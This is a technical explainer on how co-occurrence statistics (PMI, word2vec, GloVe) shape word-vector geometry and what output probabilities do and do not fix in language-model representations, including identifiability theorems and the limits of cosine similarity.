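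Transformers get similar flexibility from context. In later layers, "belt" has one hidden state after "asteroid" and another after "leather", so no single point has to be close to both "asteroid" and "buckle". *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (2020) extended the study of asymmetry to BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. BERT's predictions change with the sentence, so the paper estimates the conditional probabilities for a pair of words from thousands of contexts. It then compares their asymmetries with data on how readily one word makes people think of the other. A good match would support the probabilities that the network computes, but it would not justify reading p(b | a) from the cosine between two of its vectors, because the cosine is the same in both directions.

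## How co-occurrence probabilities shape word vectors

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words appear near which others in a large body of text, so the probability that their dot products approximate can be derived mathematically. For both methods, the answer involves pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance.

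### Pointwise mutual information

For two words a and b,

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Suppose "ice" has a probability of 0.001 in some text, "cold" has a probability of 0.002, and the two occur together with a probability of 0.00004. If the words were independent, their joint probability would be 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002. The pair occurs 20 times as often as that, so its PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. A pair that occurs as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 0, and one that occurs less often than that has a negative PMI.

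Dividing the joint probability by the probability of each word gives p(cold | ice) = 0.04 and p(ice | cold) = 0.02. These conditional probabilities differ, but each is 20 times the word's ordinary probability (0.04 against 0.002, and 0.02 against 0.001). PMI gives this factor, by which the presence of either word raises the probability of the other. To get p(cold | ice) back from the PMI, we also need to know how common "cold" is.

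A high PMI also doesn't mean that a pair is common. If two words each have a probability of one in a million and only occur together, their PMI is about 13.8. This is far higher than the PMI of "ice" and "cold", although the rare pair's joint probability is 40 times lower.

### What word2vec's dot products approximate

Word2vec's softmax runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes training slow. The usual version of skip-gram therefore replaces it with a yes-or-no task called negative sampling. The software collects real pairs of a word w and a neighbouring word c from the text. For each real pair it also makes k fake ones, by combining w with words drawn at random according to their frequency. It then adjusts the vectors so that they distinguish real pairs from fake ones, using the word's input vector v(w) and the neighbour's output vector v′(c):

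p(real | w, c) = σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = v(w) · v′(c)

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this training leads. Let #(w, c) be the number of times the real pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) the numbers of pairs that contain each word in its role, and N the total number of real pairs. The sampler is expected to produce k #(w) #(c) / N fake copies of the same pair. Everything that the training objective contains about this pair is then

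#(w, c) log σ(x) + [k #(w) #(c) / N] log σ(−x)

The best x is the one at which the derivative is zero. Since the derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), this means

#(w, c) σ(−x) = [k #(w) #(c) / N] σ(x)

The ratio σ(x) / σ(−x) is exp(x), so

exp(x) = #(w, c) N / (#(w) #(c)) × 1/k

The fraction before 1/k is the ratio inside the PMI, estimated from counts. Taking logarithms gives

v(w) · v′(c) = PMI(w, c) − log k

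With the numbers above, a million pairs would contain "ice" 1,000 times, "cold" 2,000 times and the two together 40 times. By chance, the two would occur together 2 times, so with k = 5 the sampler adds about 10 fake copies of the pair. Of the 50 copies, 40 are real, so the best estimate of p(real) is 0.8. Its log-odds are log 4, or 1.39, which is 3.0 − log 5. This 0.8 is the probability that the pair came from the text rather than the sampler, whereas a cosine of 0.8 is not the probability of a definite event. But p(real) depends on the training set-up. With k = 15 there would be 30 fakes, and the estimate for the same pair in the same text would be 0.57.

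Noise-contrastive estimation is closely related to negative sampling, and Levy and Goldberg use a similar derivation to show that its dot products are optimal at log p(w | c) − log k. The conditional probability p(w | c) generally differs from p(c | w), so the dot product of two word vectors can represent either a symmetric or an asymmetric probability, depending only on the training objective. Some current sentence and image encoders are trained on variants of the same yes-or-no task, and a corresponding result holds for them.

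### What short vectors change

The derivation assumes that training can set each dot product independently of the others, which requires very long vectors. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) says that the original proof requires at least as many dimensions as there are words, and that later work relaxed the assumptions. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, but their vectors had between 100 and 1,000 dimensions.

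The theorem and the software also differ in smaller ways. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of log 0, or minus infinity, which no finite vectors can produce. The original program draws its fake neighbours in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, which changes p(c) in the formula.

When the vectors are too short to satisfy every equation, training has to trade errors off against each other. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) gives the trade-off as approximately a weighted least-squares problem, in which word2vec minimises

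Σ g(#(w, c)) [PMI(w, c) − log k − v(w) · v′(c)]²

The weight g grows with the count, so the vectors reproduce the PMI of common pairs more closely than that of rare ones.

Levy and Goldberg measured how far word2vec fell short of its objective's optimum on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. With k = 1, the gap was 31.4% for vectors of 100 entries and 7.4% for vectors of 1,000. With k = 15, it was 7.8% and 6.0%. They also set the negative entries of a PMI table to zero and compressed the table with singular value decomposition. The resulting vectors missed the optimum by 24% to 266%, but could match word2vec's on word similarity tasks, though not on analogies. Closeness to the theoretical optimum is therefore a poor guide to how useful the vectors are.

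The formula also applies to the dot product of an input vector with an output vector, but most people keep only the input vectors. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *What the Vec?*, show that dot products between two input vectors approximate PMI less well. One reason is that the dot product of a vector with itself is never negative, whereas a word that seldom appears twice in close succession has a negative PMI with itself.

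Allen and colleagues illustrate the different uses of the two products with an example from a 2018 study by Asr, Zinkov and Jones. Comparing the input vector of "house" with other input vectors gives "mansion", "farmhouse" and "cottage", which are similar to a house. Comparing it with output vectors gives words such as "barn", "estate" and "kitchen", which are likely to appear near "house".

### GloVe and ratios of probabilities

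GloVe skips the yes-or-no task and fits the counts directly. If X(a, b) is the number of times that b occurs near a, it minimises

J = Σ f(X(a, b)) [v(a) · v′(b) + β(a) + β′(b) − log X(a, b)]²

as *GloVe*, a set of notes on the method, writes it out in slightly different symbols. The function f weights the pairs, and β(a) and β′(b) are the separate bias numbers that the last section mentioned. The sum leaves out pairs with a count of zero, as *Why So Down?* (2019) points out. That avoids the logarithm of zero, but it also means that GloVe doesn't use the information that two common words never occur together.

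The logarithm of the count equals the PMI plus log #(a) plus log #(b), minus the logarithm of the total. If the biases matched the word frequencies, the dot product would therefore be the PMI. But training fits the biases freely, and nothing forces them to take those values. A more reliable reading comes from subtracting the equations for two words. At an exact fit,

(v(a) − v(b)) · v′(c) = log [p(c | a) / p(c | b)] + a constant

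where the constant depends on a and b but not on c. The difference between two word vectors therefore gives, for every neighbouring word c, the log-ratio of its probability near a to its probability near b. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois reproduce GloVe's standard example, to which the last row adds the logarithms.

| | solid | gas | water | fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(c given ice) | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
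| p(c given steam) | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| Log-ratio | 2.2 | −2.5 | 0.3 | −0.04 |

"Water" is common near both "ice" and "steam", and "fashion" is rare near both, so their ratios are close to 1. "Solid" and "gas" do separate ice from steam. Apart from the constant, the vector from "steam" to "ice" should have a clearly positive dot product with the output vector of "solid" and a clearly negative one with that of "gas".

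### Analogies as equal ratios

The same subtraction explains why vector arithmetic can solve analogies. Take the full list of a word's PMIs with every word c in the vocabulary, and call it the word's PMI vector. Because PMI(w, c) also equals log [p(c | w) / p(c)], subtracting two PMI vectors cancels p(c):

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [p(c | king) / p(c | queen)]

Now suppose that for every c,

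p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

For PMI vectors, king − man + woman = queen if every context word has the same ratio of probabilities near "king" and "queen" as near "man" and "woman". If "beard" is three times as likely near "king" as near "queen", it must also be three times as likely near "man" as near "woman". If "throne" is equally likely near "king" and "queen", it must be equally likely near "man" and "woman", even if it is rare near both. In real text, this condition holds only roughly. For example, "bee" is much more likely near "queen" than near "king", but there is no matching difference between "woman" and "man".

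Sanjeev Arora and colleagues offered a probabilistic explanation in 2016, based on a model of how text is generated. Allen and colleagues object that it assumes a geometry, for instance that word vectors are spread evenly across all directions. PMI vectors can't be spread this way, because none of them has only positive entries. A word that makes some neighbours more likely than usual must make others less likely, since the probabilities of all neighbours add up to 1.

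Their own derivation relies on paraphrase. Adding the PMI vectors of "king" and "woman" multiplies the underlying probability ratios. The sum is the PMI vector for text containing both words if they occur independently of each other, both overall and near any given word c. The analogy works to the extent that "king" and "woman" together appear in contexts similar to those of "man" and "queen" together, and departures from independence account for the error.

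These equations hold for PMI vectors, which have one entry per word in the vocabulary. They carry over to shorter vectors if the compression is linear, because multiplying all PMI vectors by the same matrix leaves equal differences equal. Word2vec's compression isn't linear. When Allen and colleagues instead trained 500-entry vectors to fit PMI by plain least squares, accuracy on analogies rose from 28% to 43%.

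If we subtract the PMI vector of "queen" from that of "king", weight each entry by p(c | king) and add up the results, we get exactly the KL divergence between the two words' distributions of neighbours. Allen and colleagues found no obvious meaning for the Euclidean distance between two compressed vectors. They give only a loose justification for using the cosine, which is that words with more associations in common have PMI vectors at a smaller angle.

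### What the analogy test measures

High scores on analogy tests are weaker evidence for equal ratios than they look. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, uses the example "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" The standard method adds the step from "debug" to "debugging" to the vector for "scream" and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. If "debug" and "debugging" are close together, the step is short, and the method may pick "screaming" just because it is the nearest neighbour of "scream", even if the step points the wrong way.

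Linzen checked this on word2vec vectors with the standard set of test questions. When every word was allowed as an answer, the nearest one was the starting word ("scream" in the example) 93% of the time. Researchers normally exclude the three words in the question, and doing so gave an accuracy of 60%. But choosing the nearest neighbour of the starting word, with no arithmetic, scored 24% overall and 70% on plurals. Moving in the opposite direction still got 45% of the plurals right.

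He also reversed the questions. A consistent step from country to capital should work equally well in reverse, but accuracy on common capitals fell from 90% to 53%. For American cities and states, it fell from 69% to 17%. This drop is less surprising because many cities share a state, so the steps from city to state can't all be the same.

The effect is still real, because the arithmetic beat every baseline in every category. It was clearest in vectors trained on only two words on either side, where the arithmetic scored 53% in total and the nearest-neighbour baseline scored 11%. The objection also applies to the improvement that Allen and colleagues report. They used the same questions, and their vectors also became better at capturing word similarity, so part of the gain may come from similar words being closer together.

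### Circles, curves and maps

In the recent paper *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues go beyond the few words in an analogy and derive the arrangement of whole families of words from their co-occurrence. They set out to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve, and why a simple probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from its vector.

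They start from a symmetry, namely that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the number of months between them. April should be to June as October is to December. For convenience they replace PMI with a quantity that never goes beyond −2 or 2:

M(a, b) = [p(a, b) − p(a) p(b)] / ½ [p(a, b) + p(a) p(b)]

For a word pair that co-occurs 1.5 times as often as expected by chance, M is 0.40 and PMI is 0.41. The gap is larger for strongly associated pairs. For example, "ice" and "cold" would have an M of 1.8 and a PMI of 3.0.

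Four seasons are enough to show how the symmetry produces a circle. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these dot products, and they lie evenly spaced on a circle. With more words, linear algebra splits the table of M into a sum of patterns called eigenvectors, each with a strength, and the strongest patterns supply the entries of the word vectors. When the table depends only on the interval around a cycle, the patterns are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves gives each month the coordinates of a point on a circle, and faster waves add ripples. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval, at a rate set by σ, then for many evenly spaced words the nth wave has an amplitude proportional to

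√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

so the ripples get smaller as they get faster. For years, which don't wrap around, similar waves produce an open curve. For places the waves run across a map.

Karkada and colleagues found the expected symmetry in the counts from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and vectors made from these counts had the predicted shapes, with some exceptions. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has unusually many articles about them. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb. The theory predicts the relative size of the waves better than their absolute size, partly because no arrangement of real-valued vectors exactly reproduces the negative part of the table.

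These vectors came from a direct calculation on the table, not from running word2vec, so it isn't surprising that they reflect co-occurrence. A transformer is a harder test because its last layers depend on far more than pairs of words. Yet Gemma 2 2B, a small transformer language model from Google, also had a circle of months and a curve of years. Its hidden states for American states varied across the country much as the theory predicts if co-occurrence depends only on distance.

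### Removing the evidence

In one experiment, Karkada and colleagues altered the co-occurrence table, setting the joint probability of every pair of months to the value expected if the two words occurred independently. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the original co-occurrences, even though those had been removed from the table.

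Their explanation is that many other words vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A hidden variable t, the time of year, influences all of these words at once. Suppose that word i has its peak at time t(i) and that its probability rises and falls around this peak:

p(i | t) = p(i) [1 + g(t − t(i))]

If two words vary in frequency with the season but are otherwise independent, their PMI over the whole year depends only on the gap between their peaks. Suppose the year has just two halves, winter and summer, and "ski" and "December" are each 1.5 times as common as usual in winter and 0.5 times as common in summer. They then occur together (1.5² + 0.5²) / 2 = 1.25 times as often as they would by chance. For "ski" and "beach", which peak in opposite halves, the factor is 0.75.

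Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects the table's strongest eigenvectors, because the pattern runs through so many other entries. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. Karkada and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Chiang and others similarly found that vectors could still complete analogies after the removal of all sentences containing both members of a pair such as "king" and "queen".

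This result depends on the vectors being short. Vectors long enough to fit the altered table exactly would have reproduced the missing associations between months as missing. Shorter vectors can only approximate the table, and the approximation restores the associations that the rest of the vocabulary implies. For these vectors, the dot product of "January" and "February" is a better guide to how the two months are related in ordinary text than the pair's count in the text the vectors came from. The circle still comes from co-occurrence, which follows a circular pattern here because the seasons repeat each year.

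### Hierarchies

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same method to "is a" relations, such as a bird being an animal and an animal being an organism. The relations come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. On average, words that are closer in the hierarchy occur together more often, and their association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them.

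They derive a branching arrangement from this. In a small hierarchy that divides words into plants (flower, tree) and animals (bird, fish), the strongest eigenvector has the same sign for every word. The next has opposite signs for plants and animals. Weaker ones separate bird from fish and flower from tree. Broad divisions come first because they involve more words and account for more of the table.

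Nava and Wyart tested this on many trees of 15 words each, leaving out ambiguous words, for which the theory makes no clear prediction. Vectors computed from Wikipedia-style co-occurrence counts matched the predicted patterns far better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. So did the unembedding vectors of a Gemma model with two billion parameters.

Nava and Wyart were challenging a different explanation of the same arrangement, which Kiho Park and colleagues proposed in a 2025 paper. Park and colleagues reasoned that steering a model from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that the text is about an animal. The step from "animal" to "bird" should therefore be at right angles to the direction for "animal". Nava and Wyart found nearly right angles in Gemma, but they also found them in vectors computed only from a smooth curve of co-occurrence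 against distance. Near-right angles therefore don't prove that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

However, the explanation of where the arrangement comes from is compatible with the explanation of what it does. Differences between unembedding vectors set the log-odds of tokens regardless of what shaped the vectors during training.

### Geometry without shared next words

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026), a study of next-token training, gives reason to doubt that co-occurrence statistics fully explain the geometry. The paper begins with a problem for the statistical account, under which two contexts should get similar hidden states if the same words tend to follow them. A context of hundreds of tokens is almost always unique, so the training data contain only one next token for it. According to existing theory, training on such data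 for long enough should push the hidden states for all different next tokens equally far apart, so that "car" would be as far from "truck" as from "dog".

They trained small transformers on artificial languages in which each context has exactly one continuation. In the simplest language, an input consists of an identification number, a shade and a type of shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle", and the correct output is the single token "red circle". The 800 inputs map to eight outputs, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. As outputs, "red circle" and "red square" are unrelated tokens, and no context is followed by both.

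Early in training, the last hidden states were nevertheless arranged by colour and shape. Hidden states for inputs that shared an attribute had larger dot products, and for some models the correlation between dot product and number of shared attributes was close to 1. With further training, this arrangement faded and the hidden states approached the equal spacing that the theory predicts, especially in the larger models. In two more complex languages with simple grammars, the arrangement also formed and then faded, though narrow models kept much of it in the most complex language.

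The experiment shows that the hidden states of different contexts can become similar even when the contexts share no next tokens. Co-occurrence still plays a possible role, because "dark red" and "light red" both occur in inputs followed by the same four outputs, from "red circle" to "red star". A table counting input tokens against outputs would therefore group them by colour. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and decline with a model that only adds up the vectors of its input tokens and scales the sum to length 1, which suggests that such counts may be enough to start the process.

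The decline is harder to reconcile with "nothing more", because the text and its statistics stayed the same throughout training while the geometry changed. When Zhao and colleagues left out the scaling step in their simple model, the arrangement by attributes remained at the end. The geometry therefore depends on the architecture and the length of training as well as the statistics. How far this applies to large models is uncertain. They are usually trained on each text about once, not thousands of times, and training may stop long before the spacing evens out. The first few tokens of a text also form short contexts that recur with different continuations.

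A weaker version of the claim holds for word2vec and GloVe. These methods learn only from pairs of neighbouring words, so everything their vectors contain about language must come from co-occurrence. However, the number of dimensions determines whether the vectors for the months form a circle after the counts of months occurring together are removed, and the sampling method determines whether a dot product approximates pointwise mutual information (PMI) or a conditional probability.

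Transformers use more information than how often pairs of words occur together. In Gemma, the representation of "May" moves back towards its place in the circle of months when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. A model with one fixed vector per word could not do this. Other features come from how text is split into tokens. Because Gemma reads numbers digit by digit, its hidden states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more similar than the closeness of the years would explain. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn the statistics of pairs before more complicated ones, and some researchers argue that different models converge on a similarity structure close to PMI. Both would explain why the shapes derived for word vectors also appear in transformers. But the proofs cover only word vectors, and the evidence for transformers is that their representations have similar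 shapes.

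## What output probabilities fix and leave open in the geometry

Next-token training scores a language model only on its output probabilities. It is easy to construct two sets of vectors that have different angles and distances but give the same probabilities for every text. The model's predictions are then no reason to prefer one set's angles and distances to the other's. So if two models arrange the months in the same circle, this does not show that the circle is needed to predict text well.

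### The same probabilities from different vectors

In the toy model, the hidden state is (2, 1) and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (0.8, 0.6) for "dog" and (0, −1) for "car". Multiplying the first coordinate of every hidden state by 4 and dividing the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 4 changes the hidden state to (8, 1) and the unembedding vectors to (0.25, 0), (0.2, 0.6) and (0, −1). The logit of "dog" is still 8 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. The factor of 4 cancels in every dot product, so no probability changes in any context.

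| | Original vectors | Rescaled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of cat, dog, car | 0.44, 0.54, 0.02 | 0.44, 0.54, 0.02 |
| Log-odds of dog against cat | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cosine between cat and dog | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Cosine between dog and car | −0.60 | −0.95 |
| Distance between cat and car | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| Length of the hidden state | 2.24 | 8.06 |
| Cosines of the hidden state with cat, dog | 0.89, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.43 |

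The rescaled hidden state has almost the same direction as the unembedding vector for "cat", although "dog" is still the more probable token. The opposite rescaling divides the hidden state's first coordinate by 4 and multiplies the first coordinate of each unembedding vector by 4, which raises the cosine between the vectors for "cat" and "dog" to 0.98.

One could make this change in many real transformers by editing a few stored numbers. The normalisation step before scoring usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor, which can absorb the 4. In a model with weight tying, the output would first need its own copy of the table, because the input still uses the original.

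Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the logits in a given context by the same amount. Subtracting (0.9, 0.3) from all three turns "cat" into (0.1, −0.3) and "dog" into (−0.1, 0.3), which point in opposite directions. Adding (10, 10) instead raises all three pairwise cosines above 0.99. Vectors in real models often point in a similarly narrow range of directions, which is called anisotropy. In unembedding vectors, anisotropy need not affect the model's predictions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given text encoder.

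The general rule covers far more than single coordinates. Multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix A (one whose effect another matrix can reverse), and multiply every unembedding vector by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of the inverse. Then

(A h) · (A⁻ᵀ u) = h · u

and every logit stays the same. Shifting all the hidden states is a different matter. It adds a different amount to each token's logit, so it does change the probabilities unless the model has separate bias numbers that can compensate.

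### The identifiability theorem

These changes turn out to be the only ones possible, provided that a model makes full use of its dimensions. The result goes back to Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, who built on earlier work in statistics. A sharper version appears in Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*

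Take two models with the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions d. Suppose that they give every token the same probability in every context, and pick any reference token y₀. If the first model satisfies a diversity condition, then there is an invertible matrix A such that, for every context x and token y,

h(x) = A h′(x) and u(y) − u(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ (u′(y) − u′(y₀))

The diversity condition requires that the vectors not all fit into a space of fewer than d dimensions. There must be d tokens whose differences from the reference token are linearly independent, meaning that none of these differences is a weighted sum of the others. Counting the reference token, a model therefore needs at least d + 1 tokens. There must also be d contexts whose hidden states have linearly independent differences from a reference hidden state.

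The proof uses the log-odds. With "car" as the reference token, the log-odds in the toy model are 3 for "cat" and 3.2 for "dog". The differences between the unembedding vectors are (1, 1) and (0.8, 1.6), so the hidden state must satisfy

h₁ + h₂ = 3 and 0.8 h₁ + 1.6 h₂ = 3.2

The only solution is (2, 1). In the rescaled model, the coefficients are different but the right-hand sides are still 3 and 3.2:

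0.25 h₁ + h₂ = 3 and 0.2 h₁ + 1.6 h₂ = 3.2

Now the only solution is (8, 1). Each model's hidden state is a linear function of the same list of log-odds, so the two models' hidden states are linear functions of each other. This result is the strongest support for the probabilistic reading. When the diversity condition holds, a last hidden state is a list of log-odds in coordinates that the probabilities don't determine.

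The condition is plausible for language models. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and its hidden states have hundreds or low thousands of dimensions, depending on the version. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 dimensions can't satisfy it. If the toy vocabulary contained only "cat" and "dog", the probabilities would depend only on the hidden state's component along the direction (−0.2, 0.6). The component at right angles to it could be anything, even a highly nonlinear function of the text.

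*All or None* extends the theorem to such cases and to pairs of models with different numbers of dimensions. It isolates the part of the vectors that affects the dot products and proves that this part is the same in both models up to an invertible linear map. This part has the same number of dimensions in every model with the same output probabilities, even when the full vectors differ in dimension.

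### What survives a change of coordinates

A linear map preserves straight lines, parallel lines and midpoints. If the step from "king" to "queen" is exactly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman" in one model, it is also parallel in every equivalent model that satisfies the diversity condition. This result is less useful for steps that are only roughly parallel, because how close they are to parallel is usually measured by cosine. Two directions with a cosine of 0.80 in one model could have a cosine of 0.32 in another with identical outputs, as in the example of "cat" and "dog".

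Linear probes also survive the change of coordinates. If a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries reveals whether a text is in English, a different weighted sum reveals it just as accurately after the change. *All or None* proves a related result for models that read a text followed by a question, such as "Is the text written in English?" Suppose a linear probe on one model's hidden state for the text alone can reproduce that model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the question. Under suitable conditions, every model with the same output probabilities then has such a probe. The conditions exclude probes that read parts of the hidden state that don't affect the output, because those parts could be scrambled in another model with the same output probabilities.

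Output probabilities don't fix lengths, angles or Euclidean distances, or lists of nearest neighbours, which depend on distances or angles. A claim that two concepts lie at right angles is therefore incomplete without a choice of coordinates. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

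### When the probabilities are only nearly the same

No two separately trained models have exactly the same output probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have nearly equal probabilities and still have vectors that are far from equivalent.

Their proof rearranges the token labels. In a small two-dimensional version, four tokens have unembedding vectors of the same length ρ that point in different directions: "cat" north, "dog" east, "car" south and "truck" west. Each context has a hidden state of length 1 that points in the direction of its correct token. A second model swaps "dog" and "car", along with the hidden states of their contexts. The hidden states for "cat" contexts are therefore opposite those for "car" contexts in the first model, but opposite those for "dog" contexts in the second. Linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map can turn the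 first set of hidden states into the second.

If ρ is 3, both models give the correct token a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. If ρ is 10, the probability rises to 0.9999 and the divergence drops to 0.0005. The hidden states are the same in both cases, so they are just as far from being linearly related.

The theorem still holds, because the two models disagree about tokens that almost never occur. In a "cat" context with ρ = 10, the first model gives "dog" a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the second gives it about 1 in 485 million. The difference in log-probability is large, at 10, but it adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, which multiplies it by the probability of "dog". The identifiability proof, however, gives the log-odds of unlikely tokens the same weight as any others.

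Nielsen and colleagues simulated the same construction, increasing the length of the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. They measured the similarity of the hidden states by canonical correlation, the correlation between the best-matching linear combinations of two sets of vectors. It equals 1 when an invertible linear map relates the sets, but in the simulation it never rose above 0.001. A corollary is that when each input in the training data has only one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect score and still have hidden states that no linear map relates.

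To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional last hidden state on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The images of each class formed a cluster, and the order of the clusters around the centre differed between training runs. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, but between the cars and the horses in another. These two models performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their hidden states was only 0.55.

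The experiment supports the theorem only indirectly, because these two models did not assign nearly equal probabilities. They were of similar quality, but the KL divergence between them was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, which is higher than at the start of the simulation. Two dimensions also force ten classes into something like a ring, where most classes can have only two neighbours. With more dimensions, a class could be near several others at once.

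Some neighbouring clusters still stayed together across training runs. The appendices to *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) show the clusters for all ten runs. Cars were always next to trucks and cats next to dogs, while airplanes were next to birds in only five runs.

Nielsen and colleagues also construct a distance between models for which closeness does carry over to the vectors. It compares log-probabilities without weighting them by how likely each label is. For a label y, let s(y) be the standard deviation, over all inputs, of the log-odds of y against the reference label. The main ingredient is

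standard deviation over x of [log p(y | x) / s(y) − log p′(y | x) / s′(y)]

The distance is the largest of these values across all labels and the corresponding values with the roles of labels and inputs swapped. In the simulation, it stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence fell sharply. If the distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2dε, where 0 means the arrangements are equivalent.

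This guarantee is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 models, at a distance of about 1.55, were far outside this range. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had both closer probabilities and more similar representations, including many pairs too far apart for the guarantee to apply. The bound therefore proves that some suitable distance exists, but it is not yet a practical test for language models.

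### Cosine similarity without a fixed scale

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) drew the practical conclusion for recommender systems in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* Such a system may store a vector for each user and each film, and predict a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors. Engineers then often use the cosine between two film vectors to find similar films, even though training did not use that cosine.

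The paper compares two ways of training a simple linear model of this kind. Both add a penalty on large numbers to keep the model from fitting noise. The first penalises large numbers only in the product of the two tables. Multiplying a coordinate in one table and dividing it by the same number in the other doesn't change the product, so the training objective doesn't determine the scale of any coordinate, and the cosines, which depend on that scale, are arbitrary. In the extreme case of as many dimensions as films, one permitted choice of scale makes the cosine between any two different films zero.

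The second method penalises each table separately, much as weight decay does in neural networks. This fixes the scales, which makes the cosines unique. But in experiments that Steck and colleagues cite, the first method predicted unseen data better.

Steck and colleagues also ran both methods on simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. With vectors of 50 entries, the item similarities from the first method looked very different across reasonable choices of scale. Their analysis covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, since different layers may have different penalties, but they don't demonstrate this.

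Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective instead of the cosine. He argues that requiring every vector to have length 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale coordinates, because rescaling would change the lengths. Normalising after training is too late, since the arbitrary scales have already affected the vectors' directions. Normalising during training is sensible advice, and CLIP and many sentence encoders already do it.

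The proof behind it has a gap, however. It includes the claim that no rescaling can keep all the lengths at 1 unless the vectors leave some dimension unused. Two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with a cosine of 0, are a counterexample. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine is now 0.5. Dividing the user vectors' coordinates by the same factors keeps every user-item dot product the same.

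With many normalised vectors in varied positions, rescaling single coordinates is no longer possible, but ruling out every invertible matrix that changes lengths takes more vectors. In 768 dimensions, a matrix can distort lengths in 295,296 independent ways, and each vector whose length must stay at 1 rules out at most one of them, so 50,257 normalised unembedding vectors would not be enough by themselves. CLIP normalises both its image vectors and its caption vectors, and it has so many of each that only rotations should remain. Rotations don't change angles.

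Even a unique cosine need not measure similarity of meaning. Steck and colleagues leave this question open for their own second method.

### A principled choice of angle

Another response is to choose the coordinates deliberately. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch did so in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). They begin with pairs of concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, and look for a way to measure angles that puts the directions of such concepts at right angles. They call the result a causal inner product. Under their assumptions, one can compute it from the unembedding vectors:

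⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. Stretching a coordinate increases its variance accordingly, so the inverse of C cancels the stretch. The causal inner product therefore gives the same angle between two unembedding differences in all equivalent models. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* describes this inner product as a change of coordinates, after which the ordinary dot product can compare hidden states and unembedding vectors in one shared space.

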